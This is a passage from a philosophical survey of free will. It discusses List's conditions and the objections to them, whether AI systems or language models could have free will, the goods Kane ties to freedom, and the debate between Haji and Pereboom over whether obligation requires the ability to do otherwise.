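As a criticism of List's definition, this objection assumes what it needs to prove, because List does not claim that his three conditions are sufficient for responsibility. The demand that free will make blame fair comes from the responsibility definition. The objection is stronger against List's appeal to the law. He says that judges apply something like the three conditions when they distinguish a premeditated crime from an accident caused by a sleepwalker. That is evidence of what judges look for, but not that it is enough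 to make blame fair. If fair blame also requires that nothing determined the crime, judges are looking for too little, and List's account gives no reason to think otherwise.

Wright has a second argument that does not mention blame. Someone in London wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day, and decides to stay at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of his body were always going to be in London on Saturday. He cannot go to Manchester without them, so it seems that he could not have gone. Wright supports this with the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red lamp lights if an atom gets through, and a green one lights if it hits the surround. The machine is deterministic, but the results vary because the atoms set off slightly differently. Before a firing, we may say that either lamp can light. Once an instrument has measured this atom's path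 and we know it will pass through, it is hard to go on saying that the green lamp can light this time.

List would say that Wright is mixing two levels of description. But most people accept the premise that connects them, that a body cannot be where its atoms cannot be, and that premise does not depend on a theory of free will. The comparison with the lamps suggests that List has shown only that people in Mara's state of mind sometimes leave the money, which is weaker than the claim that she was able to leave it that evening. This objection is more serious than the first, and the two philosophers can argue about it without asking what she deserves.

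### AI systems

Since the three conditions mention neither morality nor biology, List can apply them to machines. A chess computer does not meet them, because we can explain its moves just as well by treating them as the output of a fixed rule. But List thinks there would be good reason to attribute free will to an AI system so complex that nobody could explain its behaviour without referring to its goals, beliefs and options. This would be so even if its algorithms were deterministic, it was not conscious and it acted only when prompted. He does not try to settle whether any current system meets the conditions. A system that did would be morally responsible only if it were also capable of moral cognition.

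Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from responsibility. He argues that it requires an agent who takes on commitments, and that such an agent must have states that mean something to it and must regard its acts as its own. He identifies this kind of agency with the free will relevant to responsibility. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer that shows 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks that the words language models produce likewise mean something to people but nothing to the model. Choosing the next word partly at random makes the output vary, but it does not make the model the author of what it writes. He concludes that these models lack free will and that responsibility remains with the people who build and use them.

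List agrees that unpredictability is not freedom, but he and Keshet disagree partly about the facts. Keshet infers from the way language models learn to predict text that their states mean nothing to them. List thinks that whether such systems have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and he cites researchers who found that language models form internal representations of space and time. The rest of the disagreement is about what "free will" means. If a model met List's three conditions but never regarded an act as its own, List would say that it had free will and Keshet would say that it had none, without either being wrong about the machine.

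### Deliberation, achievement, love and dignity

If free will is not simply whatever blame requires, people may need it for other things. Kane listed several in his 1996 book *The Significance of Free Will*. A blog commentary, also called *The Significance of Free Will* (2012), quotes his claim that the freedom to be ultimately responsible is necessary for "genuine creativity, autonomy, desert and the like". The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2010 text, citing Kane, adds the dignity of persons and the value of love and friendship.

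In a later essay, Kane defined free will as a person's power to be the "ultimate creator and sustainer" of at least some of her purposes. To show that this requires more than the ability to do otherwise, he imagined a world in which God has fixed everyone's motives but left room for accidents. An assassin aims at the prime minister but hits an aide because of an undetermined twitch in his arm. Someone who dislikes cream presses the wrong button on the coffee machine. Both could have done otherwise, since the twitch or the slip might not have happened. Kane thinks they still lack free will, because they can depart from the purposes God gave them only by mistake.

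He grants that many freedoms worth wanting, such as freedom from coercion, addiction and political oppression, could exist in a deterministic world, but insists that at least one could not. He acknowledged in 1996 that compatibilists can usually redefine creativity and autonomy so that neither requires that freedom. Some goods seem to lose something when redefined this way, and others do not.

Deliberation loses very little if the past has already settled what we will do. In his book review *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Pereboom gives the example of someone deciding whether to donate to Oxfam. As far as she knows, she may give the money, and it would feed hungry people. That is enough for her to count the good it would do as a reason to give, even if the past has already settled that she will keep her money. The same can be said of Kane's law graduate, who has to choose between Chicago and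 New York without knowing which she will choose.

Achievement raises the questions of whether a piece of work is original and whether its creator deserves credit for it. Caruso, though a skeptic about free will, has argued that genuine originality is possible in a deterministic universe. Einstein thought he deserved no credit for his own work. Whether someone deserves credit is so close to whether someone deserves blame that it hardly counts as a separate role for free will.

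Some theologians have held that love of God would be a sham if the believer could not have withheld it. This is less convincing for love between people. Mara would be dismayed to learn that a friend liked her only because somebody had drugged him, but it would not trouble her much to learn that he could not have helped liking her, given what the two of them are like.

Dignity is harder to assess. In Lake's symposium, the libertarian John Lemos worries that Waller values people's freedom only because it is good for them. If so, others might override a person's freedom whenever doing so would make that person better off. Lemos suggests that the stronger kind of freedom that justifies moral responsibility might give people a worth that protects them from such interference. Waller replies that a society can offer therapy, education and decent housing while leaving people free to refuse. That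 is a good policy, but it doesn't explain why people have a *right* to refuse. On the other hand, a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't obviously depend on whether she could deserve blame for refusing.

### Haji on obligation

A defender of the responsibility definition can treat creativity, love and even dignity as separate topics. She cannot do this with obligation, because to be accountable is to be open to moral demands. Ishtiyaque Haji, in *Reason's Debt to Freedom* (2012), defines free will regarding an act as the ability both to perform it and to refrain from it, and argues that nobody has moral obligations without it. For Mara, the central argument runs as follows:

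1. If Mara ought to leave the money, she can leave it.
2. It is wrong for her to take the money if and only if she ought to leave it.
3. So it is wrong for her to take the money only if she can leave it.
4. If determinism is true, and it deprives people of the ability to act otherwise, she cannot leave it.
5. So in that case it is not wrong for her to take it.

The first step applies the principle that "ought" implies "can" and resembles a step in van Inwagen's argument about Henry's cat. Haji adds the more surprising claim that people are obliged to do only what they can also refrain from doing. On this view, a father who cannot help feeding his child has no obligation to feed her. Pereboom finds this odd, but when he asked his class of 70 undergraduates about the claim, a majority agreed with Haji.

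Haji extends the argument to what he calls objective reasons. He thinks a person has such a reason to do something only if she could either do it or refrain. Forgiving somebody involves having a reason of this kind. So if determinism is true and nobody can act otherwise, the owner cannot forgive Mara, just as she cannot have wronged him.

In 2012 Haji accepted that cases like that of Jones, whom a device would have stopped from voting for the Democrat, show that a person can be to blame without having alternatives. He denied that they show a person can have an obligation without alternatives, and Pereboom agrees. Unlike blaming Jones, telling him that he ought to vote for the Democrat directs him towards an act, and that direction is out of place if he cannot perform the act.

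Haji (2023) then used the point about obligation to argue against semicompatibilism. Pereboom (2024), in *Obligation and Responsibility*, a review of Haji's book, explains that for Haji a person is to blame only if her act was wrong or she believed it was. So if nothing is wrong in a deterministic world, and the people there know this, none of them is ever to blame. Fischer could not then hold that people are morally responsible even if they cannot act otherwise.

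This bears on the definition of free will more directly than Kane's list does. Before the theft, when Mara is alone with the till and undecided, she has done nothing that anyone could resent. If Haji is right, whether she ought to leave the money already depends on whether she has free will in his sense, so free will matters to ethics before the question of accountability comes up. On his 2012 view, obligation and accountability may require different powers. Jones would have had enough control to be blamed for his vote but too little to have been obliged to vote differently, and "the control that accountability requires" would pick out only one of the freedoms on which morality depends. On the 2023 view, accountability does require the ability to act otherwise, so the responsibility definition would cover that ability. But it would identify the ability only indirectly, because blame presupposes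 wrongdoing and wrongdoing presupposes the ability.

Whether determinism threatens obligation depends on what "can" means in the first step. Thompson (2013), in *Debt relief*, objects that Haji gives no reason to read "can" in some of his principles as a claim about what is really possible. Pereboom, although he is an incompatibilist, defends compatibilists on a related point. In his example, Mario speaks Italian and English, and he orders in English at an Italian restaurant in New York that has an Italian waiter and a menu in both languages. "You could have ordered in Italian" seems true, but in a deterministic world it is false if we hold the whole past and the laws of nature fixed. So there seems to be an ordinary sense of "could" that concerns a particular occasion but doesn't hold all of that fixed.

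Haji suspects that such a sense will turn out to be mere general ability, which is not enough for obligation. A driver stranded without a car keeps that ability but has no obligation to pick up a friend. Pereboom replies that this example shows only that obligation requires an ability to act on the particular occasion. Mario had that ability, and compatibilists can say that Mara did too.

Pereboom, who thinks that determinism might take away the ability that obligation requires, also argues that much of morality would remain if it did. Tax evasion would still be legally wrong, and it would plausibly still be wrong in some sense for a psychopathic killer to murder people, even if he could not stop himself and so had no obligation to stop. "Ought" can also be used without implying an obligation. We might say that Larry ought to win the lottery after a run of undeserved misfortunes, without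 demanding anything of him. Similarly, an owner who tells Mara that she ought to leave the till alone may be recommending what would be best. The recommendation makes sense as long as she might, for all he knows, follow it, and makes even more sense if it could help to persuade her.

Pereboom thinks blame would survive as well, in the form of moral protest. Haji tests this with the case of Sally, a virtuous woman who murders George after manipulators implant evil values in her. He thinks even protesting against what she did would be inappropriate, because the values are not her own. Pereboom answers that if nobody is going to restore her old values, and she still responds to moral reasons, protest is appropriate because it may help her reform.

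These replies preserve advice, moral evaluation and a kind of blame, but not moral demands. After Mara takes the money, the owner can still tell her that it would have been better to leave it, and he can press her to change. But if she had no obligation to leave it, he cannot say that she failed to meet one, and resentment, as P. F. Strawson understood it, is a response to that kind of failure. Pereboom can accept this loss because he had already given up resentment. A semicompatibilist who wants to keep resentment has to show either that "ought" does not imply "can" or that Mara could have left the money even in a deterministic world.
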